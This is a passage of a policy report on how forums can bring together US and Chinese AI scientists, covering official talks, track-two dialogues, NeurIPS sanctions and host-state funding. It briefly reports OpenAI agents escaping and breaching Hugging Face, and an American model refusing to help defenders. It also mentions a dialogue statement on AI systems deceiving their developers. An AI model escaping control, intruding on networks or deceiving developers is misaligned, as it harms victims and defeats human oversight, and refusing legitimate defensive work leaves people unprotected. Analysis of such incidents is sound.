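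WAICO is weaker as a place for rival scientists to meet. It has no Americans, and an American laboratory would need a good reason to send staff to a Chinese-led organisation that its government distrusts. The conference is more promising because researchers can attend for four days without their governments having to join an organisation.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments also held their first official talks specifically about AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to such talks the previous November. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but at a leaders' meeting rather than through these talks.

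The talks resumed in New York on 20 September 2026, this time as part of trade negotiations. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed AI during the eighth round. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about incidents.

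Washington and Beijing published separate versions of their agreement. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), kept "artificial intelligence". More seriously, Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to reveal.

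The next exchange was due in November. On the 10th, Bessent said it would go ahead in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet during the Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the promised session on risks and testing, or whether any scientists took part. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the session as scheduled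 for that month.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who led | Diplomats and security officials | US treasury secretary and Chinese vice-premier | Trump and Xi |
| Setting | Separate talks in a third country | Trade negotiations | Asia-Pacific leaders' summit |
| Known result | No joint statement, no second round | Dialogue and incident channel, announced days later | Human involvement in military decisions; unclear whether the dialogue met |

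The new talks have stronger political backing than those of 2024, but they also depend more on the rest of the US-China relationship. At the September summit, the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, and three days before they met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department again tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The leaders met anyway, which is mildly encouraging. But a serious quarrel over tariffs could get a session on AI testing cancelled, because the same officials lead the talks on both.

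### Why Washington talks to Beijing but votes against the UN

The Trump administration voted against the UN AI Panel's members and declined to back the 2026 safety report, yet it has agreed to discuss AI risk with China, its main rival. In Shenzhen, Trump again rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). These positions are consistent unless the administration objects to discussing risk at all.

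In a bilateral meeting, the United States can refuse any sentence, which it cannot do with the UN AI Panel's findings or the safety report. It can also trade one concession for another. Other countries cannot outvote it, and it does not need to satisfy a bloc of developing countries that wants technology and training.

How the United States treated the Western-hosted bodies seemed to depend on whether it could influence the text and whether China was absent. Its new dialogue is with China, so China's absence can't be essential. Control over the result seems to matter more, but it clearly isn't enough, because the United States left the IPCC despite having a veto there.

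According to Brookings, Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June summit, where the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The US administration is therefore willing to work with many countries at once when it convenes the group and sets the subject.

A simpler explanation is that China is the only other country with many companies near the frontier. An American official who worries about an AI system escaping control gains more from being able to call Beijing than from a discussion among 193 governments. Bessent's account includes both motives. He wants to prevent misunderstandings, and he told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

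### Is there still work for a third country?

Washington and Beijing evidently don't need a neutral host to talk. The American and Soviet navies didn't need one either when they agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent collisions at sea. But naval officers on both sides knew what a collision was, while American and Chinese officials have no comparable agreement on what it means to lose control of an AI system.

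Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists the reporting of AI incidents as the first item on the expected agenda for November's talks between China and the United States. The commentary comes from an account linked to China's state broadcaster and cites people close to the Chinese negotiators. The two sides would have to define a major risk and decide which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to do so.

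The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how hard this would be. No Chinese company was responsible, but according to Graylin and colleagues, the defenders used a Chinese model after an American one refused to help. Should Washington have called Beijing? If so, should it have called when the agents first escaped, when OpenAI understood what had happened, or only if the agents had reached a Chinese network? A treasury secretary and a vice-premier who are also negotiating tariffs are unlikely to answer such questions well.

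Each government could give the job to its own experts, but neither has an obvious team for it. In the United States, a June executive order on access to advanced models gave the leading roles to the Treasury and the security agencies, and only a consultative role to NIST, the parent agency of the leaderless CAISI. China's expertise is spread across a network of institutions, and it is unclear who would speak for all of them. Graylin thinks the most basic obstacle is that the United States lacks both a team that could carry out a technical agreement and domestic political support for one.

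A third country could therefore help prepare the material. Singapore is well placed because its exchange already includes researchers from both sides and has worked on incident reporting. It could ask the two groups to classify the same invented incidents separately, then compare their answers. Disagreements would show which definitions need work, and neither government would have to reveal a real failure. The Group of Scientific Experts did similar groundwork with seismic data.

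Governments will not give a neutral host such as Singapore the details of a real breach at a military contractor. They may prefer to take ideas from unofficial US-China dialogues they already know, and they could ignore whatever Singapore produced.

Even so, direct talks probably make a good technical host more useful than before. Washington and Beijing have promised each other a warning channel, so they now need a shared definition of an AI incident. They had no use for one in 2025, when they had no dialogue.

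## How are scientists from rival blocs recruited and kept?

To help the United States and China define an AI incident, organisers first have to get American and Chinese experts to attend a meeting, and then to return for the next one. They can ask governments to nominate people, let anyone apply, or choose the participants themselves.

Letting governments nominate members gives a forum its best access to those governments. Officials who nominate someone have some reason to read what the forum produces, and their nominee usually knows whom to brief at home. But a government can send a loyal official instead of its best scientist, or refuse to send anyone, as the United States did when it stopped nominating authors for the IPCC.

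Open application brings in people whom officials and organisers would not have thought of. It also gives influence to whoever sorts the applications, as UN officials did for the UN AI Panel. Personal invitation is quicker, and a Turing Award winner is more likely to answer a colleague's letter than to fill in a form. Pugwash recruited this way, and Singapore's committee of well-connected researchers probably helped recruit people the same way. But organisers tend to invite people they already know, and no government has promised to listen to the participants.

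| Route | Access to governments | Expertise | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government nomination | Strong | Depends on whom the government will send | Weak, because the government can withhold a name |
| Open application | Weak, unless governments confirm the choice | Widest pool, but much sorting | Good, if outsiders can see how the sorting works |
| Personal invitation | Depends on the guests' own contacts | High, within a narrow circle | Strong towards governments, weaker towards the organisers |

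### Invitation without a host government

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the clearest current example of recruitment by invitation. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, organised the meeting with a Berkeley research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

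The staff who ran the meetings formed the Safe AI Forum, which began as a project inside FAR.AI. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced its independence in May 2025, though FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined its board. The Forum takes no money from companies that develop AI. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* records two grants totalling $1,167,513, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Both foundations are American, which might raise suspicion in Beijing. The series has no host state, but it has used a state-backed host in Shanghai, where the Forum's partners were Yao's own institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

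Every meeting has ended with a joint statement. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* show who came back over the first four:

| Meeting | Subject of the statement | Signatories | From Chinese organisations | Had signed before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated safety research and governance | 19 | 4 | – |
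| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that AI developers should not cross | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, safety guarantees, verification | 31 | 11 | 16 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | 32 | 15 | 21 |

The share of returning signatories rose from just under half in Beijing to about two-thirds in Shanghai. Some returning signatories are the organisers' own staff, but without staff the Shanghai figure is still 17 of 28. The lists are slightly uncertain because FAR.AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, adds Zhang and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song to the Venice signatories.

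If Zhang did sign in Venice, seven people signed all four statements: the four founders; Gleave and the Forum's director, Fynn Heide, who ran the meetings; and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance. Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and professors Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Robert Trager of Oxford signed every statement but the first. Six of the original 19 signatories never signed again. The series therefore depends on about a dozen committed people, with others joining for a meeting or two.

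Location affects who comes. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research signed only in Beijing. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta signed any of the four. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory took part in Shanghai but is not listed as a signatory.

In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists drafted their statements and then presented them to senior Chinese officials and company executives. In Venice they met former leaders and other policy experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who signed the statement there. The dialogues have never taken place in the United States, so Chinese officials have had better opportunities than American officials to question the participants.

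The evidence that any government used the statements is much weaker. Zhang said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had drawn on them when writing policy. But he is one of the founders, he was speaking in the organisers' own announcement, and he named no policy.

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, with Oxford's AI governance institute as co-host and all four founders present. Signatories of the London statement warned that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted a legal agreement, instead of voluntary promises, in which governments and developers would agree on danger thresholds that trigger testing and delay a model's release. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders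 sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) publicised the statement in China.

### Fourteen rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a much more private dialogue since October 2019. It also recruits by invitation, but it looks for security experts and former officials to discuss the military use of AI. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds by June 2026. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private organisations, have paid for it, and the teams meet in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

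Participants described their methods in January, in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said the teams published nothing about it for the first few years. Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos, and Meserole found those about how AI systems fail especially useful. If American or Chinese officers believe that their counterparts don't understand the dangers, they have an excuse to rush their own systems into service, and a competent memo from the other side makes that excuse harder to defend.

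The teams then worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident but left out whose weapon it was, so nobody had to defend their own country. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The delegations took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider learned something about what each side feared from their choices.

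They also compared vocabulary, and each team publishes its own definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons system", so readers can see where the two countries differ. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The work is slow, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and only one more by January 2026.

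The dialogue's supporters cite Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. The two teams had reached the same understanding before then, so the dialogue could have had some influence, but the Pentagon had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 nuclear policy review. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, said only that the presidents had endorsed a principle on which the experts agreed. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the dialogue, credited the glossary with the progress. The dialogue may have helped Chinese officials become comfortable with the idea, but so far only its participants and funder have said that it mattered.

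Participants acknowledge that the meetings don't always go well. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, said that new sanctions made the meetings harder and that tension between the two governments had limited progress. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass recalled rounds that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden advances. David Edelman, another American participant, thought mutual interest kept the meetings going despite a lack of trust.

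The Brookings dialogue is one of many unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. Concordia AI counts 12, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. One group met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes its participants as influential experts with close government ties. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the stalling of the official talks partly on the makeup of the delegations, and want future ones to pair senior officials with real technical experts. Veterans of the unofficial talks would be obvious candidates.

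### Could a conference do it instead?

NeurIPS, the large academic AI conference, already brings together far more researchers than any dialogue. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and authors submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes to use this crowd and suggests three cheap pilots:

- a standing group that works all year and presents its conclusions at the conference;
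- a one-year track for papers that try to establish what researchers agree on;
- public debates, with surveys of researchers' opinions before and after the conference.

The questions would be technical ones that laws already depend on. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with methods that reflect the "state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which tests qualify. Governments also decide which developers a rule covers by how much computing went into training a model, and researchers disagree about whether that is a good measure of risk.

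The conference would bring thousands of experienced reviewers, a procedure for conflicts of interest and an online system for commenting without travelling. The surveys could also show how many researchers hold a view, which a panel of 40 cannot. But the respondents would not be a neutral sample. Bommasani acknowledges that companies employ many of the people who attend, provide much of the conference's funding and have staff in its leadership.

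The greater weakness is that governments would have no reason to use the answer. The IPCC's members help choose its questions, and the UN AI Panel is guaranteed a hearing at a yearly meeting of governments. None of the three pilots gives governments a role. Bommasani expects many researchers to object that policy is not the conference's job, and replies that choosing a sound test is a scientific matter. That is a good answer to the researchers, but it would not persuade a minister to listen. The conference would be more useful if it supplied evidence to the safety report or the UN AI Panel, and Bommasani suggests that the safety report could publicise its conclusions.

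A survey at NeurIPS would also be of little use on US-China questions if Chinese researchers didn't attend. In March 2026, a few months after Bommasani's proposal, many of them were considering staying away.

### What keeps people away

On 23 March 2026, the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook for that year's conference that linked to a US Treasury sanctions search tool. The tool covers several lists, which include dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the handbook implied that staff of the listed organisations, and even their collaborators, could not take part. Senior Chinese researchers resigned from conference roles, and the China Computer Federation urged members to disengage unless the rule changed, as Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring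 Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported.

The China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. Baptista reported for Reuters that it promised to spend the money on domestic conferences or on foreign ones that respected Chinese academics. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, quotes its complaint that the rule "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges". The organisers apologised on 27 March. They blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and limited the restriction to a shorter list, the Treasury's "specially designated nationals", according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

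The original rule lasted four days. Its effect on Chinese attendance will only become clear at the conference, due in Sydney this December. Moving the meeting to Australia had not removed the problem, because the foundation that runs it must obey American law. Similarly, in May 2019 the engineering association IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then reversed the decision within days, after the US government clarified the law.

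American export rules can also restrict conversation. Telling a foreign national about certain unpublished technology can count as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in California. Published research is exempt. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, look for subjects that participants can discuss without spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or accidentally revealing what their own side's systems can do. Sticking to published work avoids most of the risk, but it leaves out companies' newest results, which employers rarely let staff discuss anyway.

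Chinese officials also worry about leaks. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that they were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. According to that report, as summarised in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that those who did travel had to report their contacts in detail afterwards.

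GZERO Media (2025) points out that officials in several technology centres gave this as advice, not as a formal ban. All these accounts rely on one newspaper's unnamed sources. Still, the advice would be a good reason to meet elsewhere. Chinese researchers went to Singapore two months after the report, and Yao and Zhang travelled to London a year later.

Host countries can also keep scientists out by refusing them visas. Before the 2019 NeurIPS conference in Vancouver, Canada refused visas to at least 15 of 44 people from Africa who planned to attend a workshop there for Black researchers. These researchers did not come from a rival power, but a forum that wants members from most of the world has to deal with such refusals. In 2020 the United States barred entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions it connected to the Chinese military.

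Some people have permission to travel but fear what will happen when they return. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and colleagues analysed a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, taken in late 2021 and early 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 65% worried about collaborating with China. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. The survey was also taken near the end of the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that had prosecuted several academics before it closed in February 2022.

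Russian scientists face a greater danger. In 2022 and 2023, Russia arrested three specialists in high-speed flight from one institute in Novosibirsk for treason. Their colleagues protested in an open letter that the institute had checked the men's material for secrets before they presented it at international conferences. A court sentenced one of them, Anatoly Maslov, to 14 years in prison in 2024. Even a neutral host cannot fully reassure Russian scientists after such a case.

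### When CERN shut its door to Russia

The hosts and organisers in these cases wanted scientists to come, but CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, deliberately excluded some. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states decided not to renew cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus. The Russian agreement ended on 30 November 2024, and almost 500 people attached to Russian institutions lost their access.

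CERN's decision depended on a scientist's employer, not nationality. A Russian physicist employed by a German or Italian university could continue working with CERN. CERN also kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, because the institute is an international organisation with several member states. This allowed some scientists working in Russia to stay involved, which angered Ukrainian critics.

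Supporters of the decision argued that normal cooperation would lend respectability to a government that had attacked Ukraine, an associate member of CERN. The heads of many Russian universities had also publicly endorsed the invasion. Opponents, including the physicists' group Science4Peace, replied that CERN was punishing individuals, including some who had spoken against the war, for their government's actions. They also noted that CERN had kept working with Soviet scientists after the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan.

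The ban was unlikely to change Russian policy, as its opponents said, but its supporters mostly wanted to register a protest and avoid helping Russian institutions. For a scientific forum, the exemption for people with foreign employers solves only part of the problem. A physicist who leaves Russia to stay at CERN still contributes expertise but no longer has colleagues or officials at home to brief. American climate scientists kept their ties at home when their universities found another way to nominate them to the IPCC. The closest equivalent for Russian physicists was the institute in Dubna.

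### What brings people back

Counts of signatures and rounds do not show why people return. No organiser appears to have compared meetings that used a particular method with meetings that didn't. The remaining evidence is testimony from people who stayed, and those who left might give a different account.

Meserole considered dinners and side conversations very important. The two teams had met in person before the pandemic forced them online, and Meserole believed the relationships they had formed kept the dialogue going. Its survival is consistent with this, though the participants had other reasons to continue. IDAIS's strong core of returning participants also suggests that familiarity helps, but its four founders would have come back to their own meetings anyway.

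Work between meetings gives participants a reason to return. The Tsinghua centre draws on a pool of roughly 30 Chinese experts, who discuss the subject among themselves even when they cannot attend a round. Sisson wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* with members of the Chinese delegation. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua for a seminar on AI safety.

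A result that scientists can use at home helps them justify the trip to an employer or a ministry. Edelman, a former official, said that people in government have no time for "100-hour dialogues", so they depend on experts who do. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start official AI talks. The next month, the Tsinghua researchers were able to publish a collection of proposals based partly on what they had learned in the earlier rounds. Their work had been of limited use to officials while the two governments weren't talking.

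Scientists also depend on funders who can stop paying for their travel. The Chinese science association made NeurIPS harder to attend just by closing applications for travel funding. A forum that pays for its guests' travel can protect them from such decisions, but it can't help if officials also refuse them permission to leave.

Confidentiality and joint drafting are harder to combine, because people speak more freely when nobody will publish what they say but then have less to show for it. The Brookings dialogue stayed private for years and IDAIS has published a statement after every meeting, and both have lasted. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) shows a workable compromise. The committee's dialogue on the digital economy, which held its eighth meeting in Beijing that October, keeps discussions off the record but publishes a list of delegates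 and joint recommendations.

### Can people who need permission speak for themselves?

A scientist who needs an official's approval to travel, and may have to report on every conversation, is less free than the term "personal capacity" suggests. Many of the Chinese participants in these dialogues work at state universities or public laboratories. Two signatories in Shanghai came from a think tank under China's industry ministry. The Americans have more legal protection, but they also have some ties to government. Kahl, Hass and Edelman are former officials, and some may hope to serve again.

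One test of these scientists' independence is whether they take positions that are inconvenient at home. The London statement is partial evidence that they do. Its signatories said that delaying a release was especially important for models that anyone can download, because developers cannot recall them. Yao and Zhang signed even though Chinese companies lead the world in such models. But the statement criticises neither government and does not mention American chip controls or Chinese censorship.

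Xiao's articles show a similar limit. In the June 2026 collection, she asked Washington to change its mindset but did not ask the same of Beijing. She was more even-handed in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), where she called it remarkable that the two governments had gone over two years without official talks on AI.

Participants who need permission can therefore probably speak for themselves about how AI systems fail and which precautions would help, as long as their government has not taken a firm position. They are much less likely to criticise that government in front of foreigners. Organisers can help participants speak for themselves by asking technical questions and leaving countries out of the scenarios, as Schneider did. Supervision can also be useful, as it may have been at Pugwash, because the officials who debrief the delegates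 will hear what the other side said.

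## What must a host supply for a forum to outlast a change of government?

A new government in the host state may not want to keep a forum going, and it can end one quietly by leaving a line out of the budget or recalling a few officials. How easily it can do so depends on what the previous government supplied: legal standing, entry for delegates, premises, staff and money.

### Legal standing

Legal personality lets an organisation sign contracts, employ people and hold money in its own name. A forum without it is legally a project of whoever runs it. A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an organisation and its host state that settles the organisation's status there. In Switzerland, an organisation's immunity also depends on its own statutes and on any protocol between its members, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Immunity of international organisations*.

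The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) lets the government grant an organisation inviolable premises and archives, immunity from lawsuits, and exemption from taxes, customs duties and Swiss entry rules. Inviolable archives could be especially valuable to an AI panel, because companies would be more willing to share confidential test results if no Swiss court could seize the panel's files.

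To qualify, a body must be non-profit, be active in international relations and be of "special interest to Switzerland". It must also belong to one of the Act's categories, few of which suit a lasting scientific forum:

| Category | Main condition | Fit for a scientific forum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-governmental organisation | Most members are states, public-law bodies or bodies with governmental functions | Good, if public institutes or academies are the members |
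| International institution | Governmental functions, and recognition in a treaty, a resolution or a policy document by a group of states | Possible, if governments give it a formal task |
| Independent commission | International support and a mandate that is limited in time | Poor for a permanent body |
| International conference | Most participants represent states or international organisations | Poor for experts who serve in a personal capacity |
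| Non-governmental organisation | An association or foundation under Swiss law | Easy to set up, but no immunities |

A meeting like the Singapore Exchange would therefore probably not qualify as an international conference in Geneva. An organisation of academies and testing institutes has a better chance. Only a majority of its members must be public bodies, so a private academy could still take over a lapsed seat, as one did at IIASA.

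Organisers can avoid the problem by putting a forum inside an existing international organisation. This is quicker than negotiating a treaty, but the parent organisation's members then have a say in who may take part. A forum inside CERN, for instance, would have had to deal with CERN's exclusion of Russian institutions in 2024.

A later Swiss government would find it harder to withdraw legal status than money. It may rescind an agreement or revoke privileges if it finds abuse. But subsidies come out of the budget, and even a treaty that promises them is subject to parliament's power over spending. The government can also suspend a subsidy, or demand it back, if the recipient fails to do its job despite a warning.

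Switzerland rarely has a change of government in the British sense, because its largest parties share the seven seats of the Federal Council, the country's executive. A forum in Geneva will therefore survive an election more easily than one in London, though the Swiss parliament can still cut its budget.

### The duty to let people in

A host can be bound by an agreement to admit people and still shut someone out. Under the headquarters agreement of 1947, the United States must not impede people whom the United Nations has invited, whatever its relations with their governments. On 8 November 1988 the Palestine Liberation Organization, a UN observer, requested a visa for its chairman, Yasser Arafat, to attend the General Assembly in New York. The US secretary of state refused.

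The State Department replied that Congress had accepted the agreement only on condition that the United States could bar people who threatened its security. In the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988), the UN's legal counsel rejected this argument because Congress's own wording made an exception for the UN district and the route to it, the only places Arafat had asked to enter. Washington had also not alleged that Arafat's presence at the UN would endanger the country.

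The UN General Assembly passed *43/48. Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988) on 30 November by 151 votes to 2. It declared the refusal a violation of the host's legal obligations and urged Washington to reverse it, but Washington would not. Two days later the Assembly passed *43/49. Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988) by 154 votes to 2, which moved the debate on Palestine to Geneva for 13–15 December. The rest of the session's agenda was unaffected.

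The agreement did not get Arafat into New York. The debate went ahead because the UN had a second office in Geneva and nearly all its members were willing to go there. A small forum with one office and one main funder would have had much more trouble. Video has since made such exclusions easier to work around. When the United States refused visas to Palestinian leaders again in 2025, the Assembly let President Mahmoud Abbas speak by video. But scientists who meet only by video miss the dinners and side conversations.

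The 1947 agreement requires the United States to grant visas "as promptly as possible" but sets no deadline. A headquarters agreement for an AI forum should set a deadline in days and cover visiting experts and reviewers as well as staff. It could also let the forum move a meeting abroad at the host's expense if the host refuses someone entry.

### Premises and staff

Premises are the easiest part to supply. Switzerland can give an international organisation an interest-free building loan, repayable over up to 50 years, or provide rooms and equipment. A panel that mostly meets online needs only a small office.

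The harder choice is between borrowing civil servants and employing an independent secretariat. Seconded civil servants cost the forum little, can start quickly and know which officials will read the report. The Swiss law allows the government to supply staff as a subsidy in kind. But a ministry can recall seconded staff, and they may hesitate to offend the employer they will return to. Independent staff answer to the forum's chair or council, but they cost the forum more and may know less about what governments need.

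The International AI Safety Report mostly uses the first model, since the British AI Security Institute supplies most of its secretariat. According to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), the prime minister's new AI taskforce took over responsibility for the institute in July 2026. The report's other staff work at Mila in Montreal, so some of the knowledge would remain even if Britain withdrew its staff. As a sensible compromise, the forum could employ the head of the secretariat and a few editors directly, and borrow technical specialists for a year or two at a time.

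### Who can stop the money

| Arrangement | Who can end it | How suddenly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual grant | The host's government or parliament, by not renewing it | Within a year |
| Multi-year commitment | The same people, usually at the end of the term | After several years, unless the terms allow early withdrawal |
| Members' dues | Members, by leaving or not paying; the largest payers matter most | After a notice period, or at once if they simply stop paying |
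| Endowment | Trustees, or heavy investment losses | Usually slowly |
| Seconded staff | The ministries that lend them | Within weeks or months |
| Independent staff | The forum's council, or whoever funds the salaries | When contracts or money run out |

Dues protect a forum from one government's change of mind only if no member pays too large a share. IIASA at first depended on two members for about two-thirds of its budget. Voluntary contributions offer even less protection, as the IPCC has found.

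An endowment gives the best protection against politicians but requires a lot of money upfront. Brookings estimated that a new international AI body needs at least $5–7 million a year. Providing that from an endowment that spends 4% a year would take $125–175 million, whereas guaranteeing the same income for five years costs $25–35 million. An endowed forum can also continue after it stops being useful, because it no longer has to convince anyone that its reports are worth paying for. For a young AI forum, five-year commitments from several governments are probably the better choice.

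### Nine renewals or one

The length of a host's commitment matters because funding can end at each renewal. Suppose, for illustration, that a forum already has its first grant and that each renewal has an independent 90% chance. With yearly grants, the forum needs nine renewals to last ten years, so its chance of surviving is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. With five-year grants, it needs only one renewal, so its chance is 90%.

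Real renewal decisions are not independent, because the same ministers often make several in a row. If a government that renewed the grant once would always renew it, the nine decisions would amount to one, and the forum with yearly grants would also have a 90% chance. If the decisions tend to go the same way but don't always, its chance is between 39% and 90%.

The ministers who set up a forum will probably renew it, but the first budget after a change of government is much riskier. Even one politician's interest can change quickly. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, found shortly before Burnham became prime minister that AI was not a priority for him. By November 2026 it was at the top of his G20 agenda, so an AI forum's request for money would probably have been better received then than in the summer.

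A five-year grant is also a bigger request, and a finance ministry that would approve another single year might refuse it. In the illustration, however, independent yearly grants would be safer only if the chance of renewing the five-year grant fell below 39%. A grant that expires just after an election gives the new government an easy opportunity to end it, so the term should run out later, when ministers have had time to find the work useful.

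### The Open Quantum Institute

Geneva has recently tried to start an international scientific institution and hand it over to others. The Open Quantum Institute originated at the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that the Swiss and Geneva authorities set up in 2019. The institute aims to give more countries access to quantum computers, which may solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers, and to find uses for them in health, energy and climate protection. GESDA also intended the institute to be a forum that supports future international governance of quantum computing.

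GESDA announced the proposal for the Open Quantum Institute in 2022 and spent about a year trying out the institute's activities. In October 2023 the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, announced that CERN would host the institute, according to the Swiss Mission in Geneva's *The Open Quantum Institute in Geneva* (2023). GESDA's *Open Quantum Institute operations kick off at CERN* (2024) records the handover on 5 March 2024. UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, funded the three-year pilot. A year after the handover, the institute was developing 18 possible uses of quantum computing, according to Yiannouli's *Celebrating one year of OQI's pilot phase at CERN!* (2025).

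This arrangement sensibly divides the work of hosting. CERN provides a home with an established legal status, UBS provides money, and GESDA leads the diplomacy and co-chairs the advisory committee. A new government in Bern could not easily close the institute by cutting one grant. But its main funder is a single company, which could lose interest for reasons unrelated to science or diplomacy.

The handover has worked, but the funding has not yet come up for renewal. The Open Quantum Institute's *Our journey* states that its founders confirmed "funding and sustainable governance" before the launch. GESDA dates the pilot to 2024–2026, although three years from the launch would end in March 2027. In 2026, The Quantum Insider's *What CERN Brings To Quantum* still described the institute as a pilot with UBS as lead partner. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly announced who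 will fund or host it after the pilot.

The institute is also an easier case than an AI panel, because most governments want access to quantum computers and finding uses for them seldom embarrasses anyone. The pilot is therefore better evidence that Geneva can house a new body than that such a body could survive a quarrel with a government or a large company.

### Three offers, and no standing body

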